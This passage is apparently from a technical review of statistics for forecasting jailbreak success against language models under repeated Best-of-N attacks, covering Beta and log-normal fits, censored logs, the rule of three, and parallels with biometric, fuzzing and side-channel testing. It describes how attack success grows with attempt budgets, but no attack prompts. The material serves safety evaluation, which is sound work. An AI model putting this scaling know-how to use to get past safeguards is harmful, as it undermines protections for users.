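The assumed rates explain these failures. If the slowest success came near attempt 1,000, step 2 gives an unbroken request about a 75% chance of success within 10,000 attempts. This estimate has little effect on the forecast when few requests remain unbroken, but largely determines it when most do. Hughes and colleagues chose the figure of 1.5 by tuning on GPT-4o-mini, which is easy to attack, and they conclude that the assumed rates should depend on how robust the model is.

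The tuning also relied on a biased curve. The chosen value made the average curve from a short run match the resampled curve from a longer one, but resampling biases the longer run's curve upward at every budget below its own cap. If the records ended at their first success, the published GPT-4o-mini curve implies a bias of roughly 5 percentage points at 1,000 attempts. Some of the improvement in the forecasts may therefore come from errors that partly cancel.

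### Where the power law comes from

If each independent attempt on a single request succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially rather than as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the power law to the mix of requests. Attacks soon break the easy requests, and the unbroken share then depends on how many very hard requests the set contains.

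Suppose the density of per-attempt rates near zero is C × p^(b−1), for some constant C. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so for large k the unbroken share is approximately

∫ e^(−kp) × C p^(b−1) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is close to the unbroken share and follows the same law. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires a density of this form near zero. With b = 0.3, the share of requests with a rate below any small value halves each time that value falls tenfold.

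This account also explains why the curve for Llama 3 8B was an exception and rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the attack broke every request within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests.

Even if the observed data follow a straight line on log-log axes, extending that line can give a wrong prediction. Kazdan and colleagues warn that the unbroken share may be a sum of two power laws, with the slower-falling one hidden at small budgets. For example, if the unbroken share is 0.7 × k^(−0.5) + 0.3 × k^(−0.05), it is 49% at 10 attempts and 31% at 100. Extending the line through those two points predicts a success rate of 88% at 10,000 attempts, but the true rate is 80%.

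They also object that the regression treats the points on the curve as independent and equally precise, even though all the points come from the same attempts and their variances differ. In their tests, the regression often predicted success rates above 100%. The version they describe can do this because it models ASR itself as a power of k. The formula that Hughes and colleagues used can't exceed 100% when a is positive.

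### A Beta model for stopped runs

A more direct approach is to model the distribution of difficulty and derive the whole curve from it. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with density

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where α and β are positive and B(α, β), the beta function, makes the total probability 1. A small α puts many requests near zero.

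If attempts on each request are independent at a constant rate, the chance that a run on a randomly chosen request is still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises its second exponent by k, so

P(T > k) = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

For large k, the probability that all k attempts fail is approximately proportional to k^(−α). The hazard at attempt t is α/(α + β + t − 1), which falls as the easy requests drop out.

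The same step gives the likelihood of a stopped log. A run that first succeeds at attempt T contributes the average of p(1 − p)^(T−1), and a run censored at the cap contributes the average of (1 − p)^N:

- success at attempt T: B(α + 1, β + T − 1) / B(α, β)
- no success by the cap: B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

The maximum likelihood estimates of α and β are the values that maximize the product of these terms over all runs. For the five-run data, α is about 0.275 and β about 4.1.

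| Attempts (k) | Observed success curve | Fitted Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 79% |
| 10,000 | none | 89% |

The fitted single-attempt rate of 6% is half the average of 1/T. The 89% forecast is very uncertain. Its approximate 95% interval runs from about 50% to nearly 100%, and even that assumes the Beta shape is correct.

### Whether the stopping rule changes the fit

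Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a difficulty distribution to the Best-of-N data as though every request had a fixed number of attempts. They later suggested replacing the beta-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts, with the beta-negative-binomial, which describes the number of attempts needed for a fixed number of successes. Kazdan and colleagues use the beta-binomial even though their sampling rule depends on earlier results, but this is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion.

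For a record with s successes in n attempts, both distributions contain the same term:

B(α + s, β + n − s) / B(α, β)

The beta-binomial and beta-negative-binomial likelihoods share the same term in α and β, and each multiplies it by its own counting factor. The beta-binomial factor is the number of ways to place s successes among n attempts. The beta-negative-binomial factor is the number of ways to place the first s − 1 successes among the first n − 1 attempts, because the last attempt must be a success. For request C, which succeeded at attempt 50, the factors are 50 and 1. For request E, which reached the cap, both are 1. The factors don't depend on α or β, so both likelihoods peak at the same values. This is the likelihood principle from the earlier section, applied to a distribution of rates instead of a single rate.

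The protection covers only fits that use the counts of successes and attempts. According to Kazdan and colleagues, the method of Schaeffer and colleagues first estimates each request's rate as successes divided by attempts, then sorts those estimates into bins and fits a distribution to the bins. When a search stops at its first success, on attempt T, that estimate is 1/T. If every request had p = 0.01, about a tenth of the estimates would be 0.1 or higher and another tenth would be below 0.0044. A distribution fitted to them would show a wide range of difficulty even though every request was equally difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right that their fit needed a correction, but the fit used by Kazdan and colleagues does not need one.

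Kazdan and colleagues also found that the binned fit was inaccurate on fixed-length data. It put too much weight near zero when the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it consistently underestimated success at large budgets on real data. Their own method gave the most accurate predictions overall on two sets of reasoning and programming problems and one set of harmful requests, judged against 10,000 recorded attempts per item.

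The assumption of a fixed success rate per request excludes any search that learns from its attempts. If the hazard fell because searches got stuck, a Beta model would wrongly attribute the fall to hard requests, and its predictions would omit the benefit of restarting those searches.

### Simulating new logs from the fitted model

The stopping rule doesn't change how the model is fitted, but it does affect how much the fit would vary between repeated tests. A parametric bootstrap can measure that variation by simulating new data from the fitted model instead of resampling the old data. For a stopped log, the tester draws a rate for each request from the fitted Beta distribution, simulates attempts until the first success or the cap, refits the model and records the new forecast. The tester repeats this many times and takes the interval from the spread of the forecasts.

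Simulating a fixed 1,000 attempts per request would make the interval too narrow, because each simulated record would contain much more information about its request than a single stopping time does. In the five-run example, the standard error of α is about 0.19, but it would be about 0.14 if the tester knew all five rates exactly.

Resampling whole requests and refitting the model each time also works, because the real runs already follow the stopping rule. Neither method accounts for the Beta shape being wrong.

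### A test from 100 to 1,000 attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this kind of forecast on jailbreaks. They fitted a beta-binomial to 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests. Their preferred method then uses the fit only for α and starts from the measured success rate at n attempts:

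predicted ASR@k = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α

If half the requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the unbroken share after 1,000 attempts is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

The predictions differed from the results of real tests at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. The largest error was about 6 points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It assigns a rate of zero to every request with no success in the first 100 attempts, but a request with a true success rate of 0.005 per attempt has a 61% chance of no success in 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of no success in 1,000.

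The test is encouraging but covers a narrow range. It extends the budget only tenfold, and the true ASR@1,000 was at least 72% in every combination, so it provides little evidence about safeguards that hold against most requests. The modified bootstrap also looked accurate until Hughes and colleagues applied it to more robust systems.

Using fewer requests increased the error from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Feng and colleagues also tried uneven budgets, drawing each request's number of attempts at random. With an average of 50 attempts per request and a target of 200, a version based entirely on the fitted Beta was within 2 points for two of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. For the third, which makes random changes to the text, it was 5 to 6 points too low.

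Stopped logs vary in length for a different reason, since their lengths depend on the outcomes, but the likelihood handles both cases. The preferred method can therefore start from the observed success rate at the cap and extrapolate with the maximum likelihood estimate of α from the stopping times. For the five runs, this gives an estimated success rate of 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.275, or 89%, at 10,000 attempts.

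The confidence interval that Feng and colleagues propose allows for error in α but treats the starting success rate as exact. If 159 requests are a sample from a larger collection, a starting rate of 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. With α = 0.4, this adds an error of 1.6 points to a forecast for ten times the budget.

They also reverse the formula to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a given success rate. Using data from 200 attempts per request, they predicted that one attack would need 466 attempts to reach a 95% success rate, and the true number was 484. In two other cases they predicted 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 320 and 223. In their discussion, they associate a small α with fast growth in risk, but under their formula a smaller α means the attacker needs more attempts.

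A tester can check a forecast on an existing stopped log in a similar way. If the cap was 1,000 attempts, the tester treats every run longer than 100 attempts as censored at 100, fits the model, and compares its prediction for 1,000 attempts with the observed curve at that point.

### Evidence against a single Beta curve

A Beta distribution can have two peaks only if they are at 0 and 1, so it cannot match the earlier mixture of requests with per-attempt rates of 0.5 and 0.001. A Beta model can also fit the early data well and fail later. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) attacked open models with up to 400 harmful requests and measured how the exponent, given by the slope of the curve, changed with the budget. Under a power law, the exponent should settle at a constant value. Under a Beta model, it can rise at first but must then level off at α. In the experiments, it rose from 0.1 at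 two attempts to more than 2 at budgets of 100 to 1,000, with no sign of leveling off.

Biroli proposes an approximately log-normal distribution for the per-attempt success rate, so the logarithm of the rate roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the share of requests left unbroken eventually falls faster than any power law. The fit treats requests that the attack never broke as censored. Dropping them instead made one model look much easier to attack.

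When the log-normal model was fitted to 100 variations of each request and extrapolated to 10,000, its estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.2. The Beta model of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 on one target and 1.9 on another. The practical difference is smaller than these ratios suggest. On the second target, Biroli's fitted values imply that only about 0.4% of requests would remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, so an error of a factor of two would change the estimated success rate by less than half a percentage point. The choice of model would matter more for a system on which many requests remain unbroken.

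The main judge in these tests was also unreliable. In a human audit of one model's responses, only 14% of those the judge flagged were harmful. With a stricter judge, whose flags were correct 79% of the time, the log-normal model still predicted better than the Beta model. Most of the experiments added random noise to the attacked model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker cannot do, but the statistical model's structure also held when the attack changed characters in the text.

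Biroli also offers an explanation for reports that power laws give way to exponential growth at large budgets. Once every request in a finite benchmark except the hardest has almost certainly been broken, the expected unbroken share is the hardest request's chance of remaining unbroken divided by the number of requests. This share falls exponentially as the budget grows. In Biroli's data, the change to exponential behavior came at a larger budget when the set of requests was larger. A curve for a fixed benchmark can therefore bend away from the power law even if the law holds for the larger collection.

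### Mixtures and unbreakable requests

If a single Beta distribution is too rigid, a tester can use a mixture of several. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit mixtures of up to four and choose the number with a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The mixture's survival formula is a weighted average of the single-Beta formulas, so forecasts remain easy to calculate.

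Tironi and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions, not attacks. From ten attempts per question, they predicted the average height of the success curve over the first 60 attempts. The mixture's average error was 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 for the method that treats observed rates as true rates. On the largest benchmark, with only five attempts per question, the criterion always chose a single Beta distribution, so the benefit there came from modeling the distribution of success rates rather than from combining several Betas. They recommend direct estimates whenever the number of attempts reaches the target budget.

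A mixture is harder to estimate from stopped logs. A mixture of four Beta distributions has 11 free parameters, and each run gives only a stopping time or shows that the run reached the cap. The forecast at very large budgets also depends mainly on the component with the smallest α, which describes the requests the log has the least information about.

The pure Beta models, single or mixed, assume that every request can be broken, so their forecasts all eventually approach 100%. Another model fits the five-run data almost as well. It treats 20% of requests as unbreakable and draws the per-attempt success probabilities of the rest from a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 5. Its likelihood is about three quarters of the single Beta's, a difference much too small to decide between them. But it predicts a success rate of 78% at 10,000 attempts, compared with 89% for the single Beta, and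 its forecasts can never exceed 80%.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack may eventually break any request, but note that larger tests would have to confirm this. A log capped at 1,000 attempts can't show whether they are right. If a request has a success rate of 1 in 100,000 per attempt, there is a 99% chance that all 1,000 attempts will fail, and the log would then look the same as if the request could never be broken.

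## Sample-size arguments in security testing

Security testers often start by asking how many failed attacks justify a claim that a system is secure. The bootstrap can't answer this, because it gives an interval of 0% to 0% for any log with no successes, however short. A much simpler calculation can, if the tester knows what counts as one independent trial. Biometric, fuzzing and side-channel testers have each had to decide this, and AI red teams face the same choice.

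### The rule of three

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts, each with chance p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n, which testers round to 3/n and call the rule of three. Other confidence levels change only the constant. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying control software trained by trial and error, uses 90% confidence, for which the constant is 2.3, so about 45 test episodes without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 5%.

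| Failed attempts (n) | One-sided 95% bound | Rule of three | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.62% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.368% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | 0.0123% |

The last column is higher because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the formula uses 0.025 instead of 0.05. A developer who only needs to show that a rate is not too high can use the one-sided bound, but a report should state which bound it gives. The lower end is zero in both cases. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that getting a lower bound above zero can take an enormous number of samples when harmful outputs are rare, which limits the exact binomial method.

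Bounding a per-attempt success rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 attempts with no successes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the corresponding numbers as 299 for a rate of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. Smaller tests often find no successes by chance. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a benchmark of 313 prompts would produce no harmful output 73% of the time.

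The test is also hard for a good system to pass. If a system's true attack success rate were 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, at least one attack would still succeed in 26% of tests with 29,956 attempts.

Even a correct bound can be less reassuring than it looks. If the true success rate equals the 95% upper bound computed from n failures, an attacker who makes n more attempts succeeds with probability 95%. With n/10 attempts the probability is 26%, and with n/100 it is 3%. The tester therefore needs many more attempts than the attacker is likely to make. To put a 5% bound on the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts on one request, the tester needs 5,841 failures, about 58 times the number of attempts the attacker makes.

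### Attempts, requests and runs

If all n attempts go to one request, the bound applies to that request's per-attempt success rate. If the tester draws n requests at random and tries each once, the bound applies to ASR@1 across the collection. The second design is of little use for estimating a persistent attacker's success rate, because ASR@100 also depends on how difficulty varies between requests. If single attempts on 100 requests all fail and the true ASR@1 equals the upper bound of 2.95%, ASR@100 could be anywhere from 2.95% to 95%, even if attempts are independent.

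Mixed designs, which make many attempts on each of many requests, are easier to misread. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts on each of 100 random requests and all 100,000 fail. If attempts are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.003% on the average per-attempt success rate for those 100 requests. The bound holds even if some requests are harder than others, because for a given average, unequal rates make zero successes less likely. It does not hold for the larger collection from which the requests were drawn. If half of all attempts succeed on 2.9% of that collection and none succeed on the rest, the average per-attempt rate is 1.45%, nearly 500 times the bound. Yet a random sample of 100 requests would miss every weak one about 5% of the time. For new requests, the sample size is 100, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.95% on ASR@1,000.

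Stopping at the first success does not change any of these bounds. If a log contains no successes, every run continued to its cap, so the log is the same as it would have been with fixed-length runs.

Kaur gives a published example of the confusion between units. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four cases, among 328 prompts, in which a response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt counted when any of its five responses was harmful, 4/328 is an estimate of ASR@5, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response could then be from 4/1,640 (0.24%) to 20/1,640 (1.2%), and the card does not give the numbers needed to narrow that range.

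Kaur argues that an adaptive search counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each informed by the last. A repeat counts as another trial only if it starts from the beginning and uses no information from earlier ones. With n = 1, the bound on the campaign's success rate is 95%, which rules out very little.

Counting whole runs can take only slightly more attempts than counting single attempts. For the earlier target of 5% for an attacker with 100 attempts on one request, a tester who counts runs needs 59 clean runs, or 5,900 attempts. A tester who counts single attempts and treats them as independent needs 5,841. With about 1% more attempts, the tester can avoid any assumption about how attempts within a run depend on each other.

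The value of a clean result also depends on how well the attack works against a system known to be weak. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. If the campaign instead succeeded against acceptable models 85% of the time, one failure would favor the acceptable model by only 1.5 to 1. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a positive control, a model that testers know to be vulnerable. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether an attack failed because the safeguard was strong or because the attack was weak.

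### Three fields and their trials

| Kind of test | What testers sample | What they can treat as independent | Whether an adversary chooses the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric false accepts | People, compared in pairs | People | No |
| Biometric attacks with fakes | Presentations of one kind of fake | People and separately made fakes | Yes, within a list of named methods |
| Fuzzing | Whole search campaigns | Campaigns with fresh random seeds | A program does, often guided by earlier results |
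| Side-channel attacks | Measurements of a device | Attacks on separate sets of measurements | Often |

### Biometric testing

ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for testing biometric systems such as fingerprint and face recognition, includes two rules of thumb. The rule of 3 is the bound already derived. Under the rule of 30, a tester who has seen at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. An error rate estimated from 30 errors has a relative standard error of about 1/√30, or 18%, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or about 30%, each way.

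The two rules differ tenfold in the number of trials they require. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, but measuring such a rate to within 30% takes about 300,000. A tester who continues until the thirtieth error is using Haldane's inverse sampling, described earlier, and can apply his correction.

Both rules assume independent trials, an assumption that biometric tests have difficulty meeting. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out how accredited laboratories test products for the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords. According to its revision history, a 2017 draft introduced an 80% confidence interval and a minimum of 245 subjects, from at least 123 different people. There are 29,890 ways to pair 245 subjects (245 × 244/2), almost exactly the number of error-free comparisons needed to bound a false accept rate at 1 in 10,000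 with 95% confidence. This probably explains the choice of 245.

Comparing 245 subjects with one another gives 29,890 comparisons, but these are not independent, because each subject appears in 244 of them. One fingerprint that resembles many others could therefore cause a cluster of false accepts. A bootstrap that resamples people, along with all their comparisons, preserves this dependence, just as resampling whole requests does in an attack log. Since 2017, the FIDO document has had separate sections on the rule of 3 and on bootstrapping for both false accepts and false rejects. Including both methods makes sense, because the bootstrap can account for shared subjects but fails when there are no errors, while the rule of 3 handles that case but assumes independent comparisons.

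Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* describes a fingerprint product with a false accept rate of 0%, against a limit of 1%. A reader needs the number of trials to interpret that zero. Showing a rate below 1% would take 299 independent trials with no false accepts for 95% confidence, or 161 for 80% confidence.

Trials of this kind involve no attacker. The FIDO Alliance changed its term from "active" to "zero-effort" impostor attempts in 2017, and according to its current definitions, comparing samples from different people does not accurately model real impostors. Laboratories test deliberate fakes separately and calculate a success rate for each "species", meaning fakes made by the same method. The limit is 15% at one certification level and 7% at a stricter one. The list of methods changes over time; for example, FIDO added deepfake video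 in 2023.

A 2017 revision of the requirements also capped the attacker at five tries. If each try has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false accept, five tries have at most a 1 in 2,000 chance, whether or not they are independent. With the cap, a per-attempt bound can be used to calculate a useful bound for the whole attack. The cap helps less against good fakes. At a 15% success rate per try, at least one of five independent tries would succeed 56% of the time. If a chatbot lets users retry without limit, its developer needs a much lower per-attempt rate to support the same claim.

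### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is an automated search for bugs in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs and detects crashes. In the simplest form, the results don't affect later inputs. The inputs are then independent draws from one distribution, and 30,000 inputs without a crash bound the crash rate for inputs from that generator at 1 in 10,000.

Most modern fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new and modifies them to make further inputs. Residual risk is the chance that the next input would reveal a bug when none has appeared so far. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that estimators designed for independent inputs systematically understate this risk, because the chance of finding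 a particular bug rises as the fuzzer collects better starting points. They call this adaptive bias. An engineer who stopped when such an estimate fell below an acceptable level might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to fall that low.

The error can be large. Suppose a search succeeds on 1 in 100,000 attempts while it explores, then finds a promising approach after 30,000 attempts and succeeds on 1% of attempts from then on. All 30,000 early attempts fail in 74% of runs, and in those runs the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the success rate. The next attempt's chance of success is 100 times that bound, and the next 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The fitted model of Kazdan and colleagues assumes a fixed success rate for each request, so it does not account for such a change either.

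A fuzzer observes whether each input reaches new code, so Böhme and colleagues propose estimating the chance that the next input will do so and using it as an upper bound on the chance of finding a bug. Attack logs have no standard equivalent of code coverage. A judge's score for partial compliance might serve as one, but a search can also jump from a flat refusal to full compliance, so a lack of visible progress would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

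The other remedy is to repeat the entire search. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. Many papers relied on a single run or ignored the variation between runs, even though a fuzzer with the same settings can perform very differently each time. Klees and colleagues urged researchers to run several complete campaigns and compare the results with a statistical test. In their own experiments, they ran 30 campaigns of 24 hours each.

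The rule of three is valid again when each trial is a whole campaign, whatever the fuzzer learns during it. If 30 campaigns of 24 hours each all fail to find a bug, the chance that another such campaign would find one is below 9.5%, with 95% confidence. This is a fairly weak claim for thirty days of computing, but it does not depend on a false assumption. The bound applies only to 24-hour campaigns, not to a campaign of 48 hours.

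### Side-channel testing

A side-channel attack extracts a secret, usually an encryption key, from physical traces such as a chip's power use or response time. A single measurement rarely reveals the key, so the attacker combines many until the correct key stands out. Evaluators often report the number needed, known as measurements to disclosure. This number is a stopping time. If the device withstands every measurement in the test, the number is censored, and the test gives only a lower bound on it.

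Measurements differ from attempts on a chatbot because no single measurement succeeds or fails. A device that withstands a million measurements has therefore survived one attack, and 3/1,000,000 would not bound any useful probability. To bound the chance that a million measurements reveal the key, an evaluator has to repeat the whole attack with fresh measurements, ideally with different keys and devices.

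The stopping time of a single attack is too noisy to describe a device, so *A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks* (Standaert, Malkin and Yung, 2009) uses a success rate, which is the probability that an attack with a given number of measurements recovers the key. ASR@k is the same kind of quantity. Evaluators can estimate the success rate by collecting a large pool of measurements and attacking many random subsets.

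The method works if the evaluator fixed the size of the pool in advance and the subsets are much smaller than the pool. If the evaluator stopped measuring as soon as the key appeared, reshuffling makes the attack look faster than it was, as in the Best-of-N bootstrap.

Side-channel evaluators usually assume that noise is independent across measurements. They also often let the attacker choose the messages that the device encrypts, which makes the test more demanding than a biometric test with random impostors. When the attacker chooses each message based on earlier measurements, reshuffling the measurements is invalid even with a fixed pool, and evaluators can estimate the success rate only by repeating the attack.

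### The claim that 200 requests are enough

Some sample-size arguments bound the success rate after a run of failures, but benchmark designers more often need to measure attacks that do succeed and tell them apart. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an unusually explicit justification for using 200 harmful questions in *GuidedBench* (this is a different team from the one behind the 2023 comparison in the first section). They resampled their results at sizes from 10 to 200 and found that the average 95% interval across attack methods was 6.21 percentage points wide at 200. They argue that differences between methods typically exceed 10 points, so 200 questions give a better than 90% chance of detecting such a difference (its statistical power).

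For tests with yes-or-no verdicts, the binomial formula gives a 95% interval about 3.92 × √(A(1 − A)/n) wide, where A is the success rate and n is the sample size. At A = 50% and n = 200, the interval is 13.9 points wide, more than twice the published average. The next table also shows the power to detect a 10-point difference between two attacks, one with a rate 5 points above A and the other 5 points below, assuming their results are independent.

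| Success rate (A) | Interval width with 200 requests | Power for a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3 points | 92% |
| 15% | 9.9 points | 81% |
| 25% | 12.0 points | 64% |
| 50% | 13.9 points | 52% |

Both calculations are correct. Huang and colleagues score each answer by the share of items it contains from a checklist written for that question, rather than with a yes-or-no verdict. The checklists average 4.3 items. Partial scores vary less than yes-or-no verdicts with the same mean. The scores are also low, with every method averaging below 30% on the main question set. Yes-or-no verdicts at the ten published averages would have intervals about 8.3 points wide on average, so a width of 6.21 points is plausible for partial scores. The power claim follows easily from that width.

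A sample of 200 requests can be too small for other benchmarks. A benchmark that counts successes would need about 520 requests for 90% power to detect a 10-point difference between two attacks that each succeed about half the time. Pairing the two attacks' results by request could reduce that to 200, but only if their outcomes had a correlation of about 0.6 or more.

The premise about typical differences is also doubtful. Among the ten averages that Huang and colleagues publish for the main question set, only 22 of the 45 pairs differ by more than 10 points, and no two neighbors in the ranking do. The averages are not fully comparable, because the researchers tested some methods on two target models and others on five. The benchmark can separate the best attacks from the worst, but 200 questions may not be enough to rank those in the middle.

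They also argue that precision reaches "diminishing returns" beyond about 100 questions. This happens with any average of independent results, because interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Doubling the sample always cuts the width by 29%, whether from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Whether a sample is large enough depends on the difference the tester needs to detect, so it can't be judged from diminishing returns alone.

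Several of the benchmark's 20 topics have only four questions each, even though the benchmark has 200 in total. If an attack failed on all four questions in a topic, the one-sided upper bound on its success rate for similar questions would be 53%.

Detecting a difference generally takes far more data than bounding a single rate. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in attack success rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, with 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level. By comparison, 299 prompts are enough to bound one model's rate at 1% if none succeeds.

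### Attacks that nobody tested

The most serious objection to all these calculations is that a real attacker doesn't draw attempts from the tester's distribution. The rule of three applies only to attempts like those in the test. If an attacker invents a new method, no number of failures with the old method limits how often the new one works.

Kaur states the point formally, with Q as the distribution of test inputs and P as the distribution the system will face in deployment. Harm could be confined to inputs that are extremely rare under Q but make up almost all of P. A test on any number of draws from Q would then probably find no harm, even though nearly every input in deployment causes it. Without an assumption linking P to Q, the test gives no upper bound on the rate of harm in deployment.

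Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for text similarity with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use, as expected of collections of harmful requests. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

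The bound does hold for a named attack with a stated budget. If a particular search fails on each of 100 random requests after 1,000 attempts per request, the upper bound on ASR@1,000 for that search is 2.95%, regardless of what other attackers may invent. This helps in checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness, or in deciding whether a public attack that needs few resources is still a threat.

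That defense is correct but gives up the broader claim of security. Suppose 90% of future attackers use the tested method and 10% use something new. With an upper bound of 2.95% for the first group and no information about the second, the overall success rate could be as high as 0.9 × 2.95% + 10%, or 12.7%. Increasing the test from 100 requests to 30,000 lowers that overall bound only to 10.01%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about new methods, so beyond a few hundred requests the tester would do better to spend the money on different attacks than on more trials of the same one.

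The biometric approach to fakes is a practical compromise in which each limit applies to one named method, from a list that grows as new methods appear. A certificate doesn't guarantee security against methods that aren't yet on the list, but readers can see which attacks it covers and how old the list is.

### Tests that can stop at any moment

The exact bounds require a plan made in advance, and testers are often tempted to depart from it. Suppose a tester wants to show that ASR@100 is below 5%, which takes 59 runs on random requests with no successes. One run succeeds. A plan for 93 runs with at most one success would have met the same standard, so the tester adds 34 more. This gives a weak system a second chance to pass, and one with a true rate of exactly 5% would now pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Allowing another extension, to 124 runs with at most two successes, raises the figure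 to 9.3%.

*CORE-RL* recommends deciding whether to take more samples as results come in, as long as certification still looks feasible. Stopping early on a system that is clearly failing can't produce a false pass, but extending a test after a failure can, unless the method accounts for the extension.

Anytime-valid methods have error guarantees that hold however often testers look at the data and whenever they stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them through betting. A bettor bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. The winnings are called an e-value, or an e-process when they are updated after each observation. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that a starting stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester can therefore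 reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the stake reaches 20.

In the example, the hypothesis to reject is that ASR@100 is at least 5%. The boldest bet puts the whole stake on each run failing to break the system. Each clean run multiplies the stake by 1/0.95, which takes it past 20 after 59 runs, so the rule of three is a special case of this test. The drawback is that a single success loses everything. A more cautious bettor acts as though the true rate were 2.5%:

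- each clean run multiplies the stake by 0.975/0.95, or about 1.026
- each successful attack multiplies it by 0.025/0.05, or one half

This test needs 116 clean runs if nothing succeeds, almost twice as many as the bold test. But a success requires only about 27 more clean runs, and the tester can continue for as long as the money lasts without inflating the error rate.

The interval version is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide whether a single prompt's rate of bad outputs is acceptable. The method draws responses until the interval lies entirely above or below the limit. Its sequence is based on Hoeffding's inequality and suits limits of several percent but not rare events, because the intervals are wide enough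 for outcomes that vary as much as a coin toss, whatever the true rate. After 30,000 attempts with no successes, the upper end would still be about 1%, a hundred times the rule-of-three bound. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take hundreds of millions of attempts.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) apply betting-based tests to audits in which each test case can depend on earlier results, in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They test two hypotheses side by side. The "model's" hypothesis is that the system meets a target score on every group of inputs above a minimum size. The "auditor's" hypothesis is that the auditor's search strategy will find a group below the target within a preset budget of m observations and test only failing groups from then on. Rejecting the model's hypothesis shows that the system has a weakness, while rejecting the auditor's means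 that the system passed this particular audit.

An auditor who finds a weakness can stop at once and declare a failure, but declaring a pass takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that before observation m, a valid test's chance of correctly declaring a pass cannot exceed its permitted rate of false passes, because an adaptive auditor who has found nothing yet might still find something later. Being able to stop at any moment therefore helps testers who want to prove a failure much more than developers who want early proof of safety.

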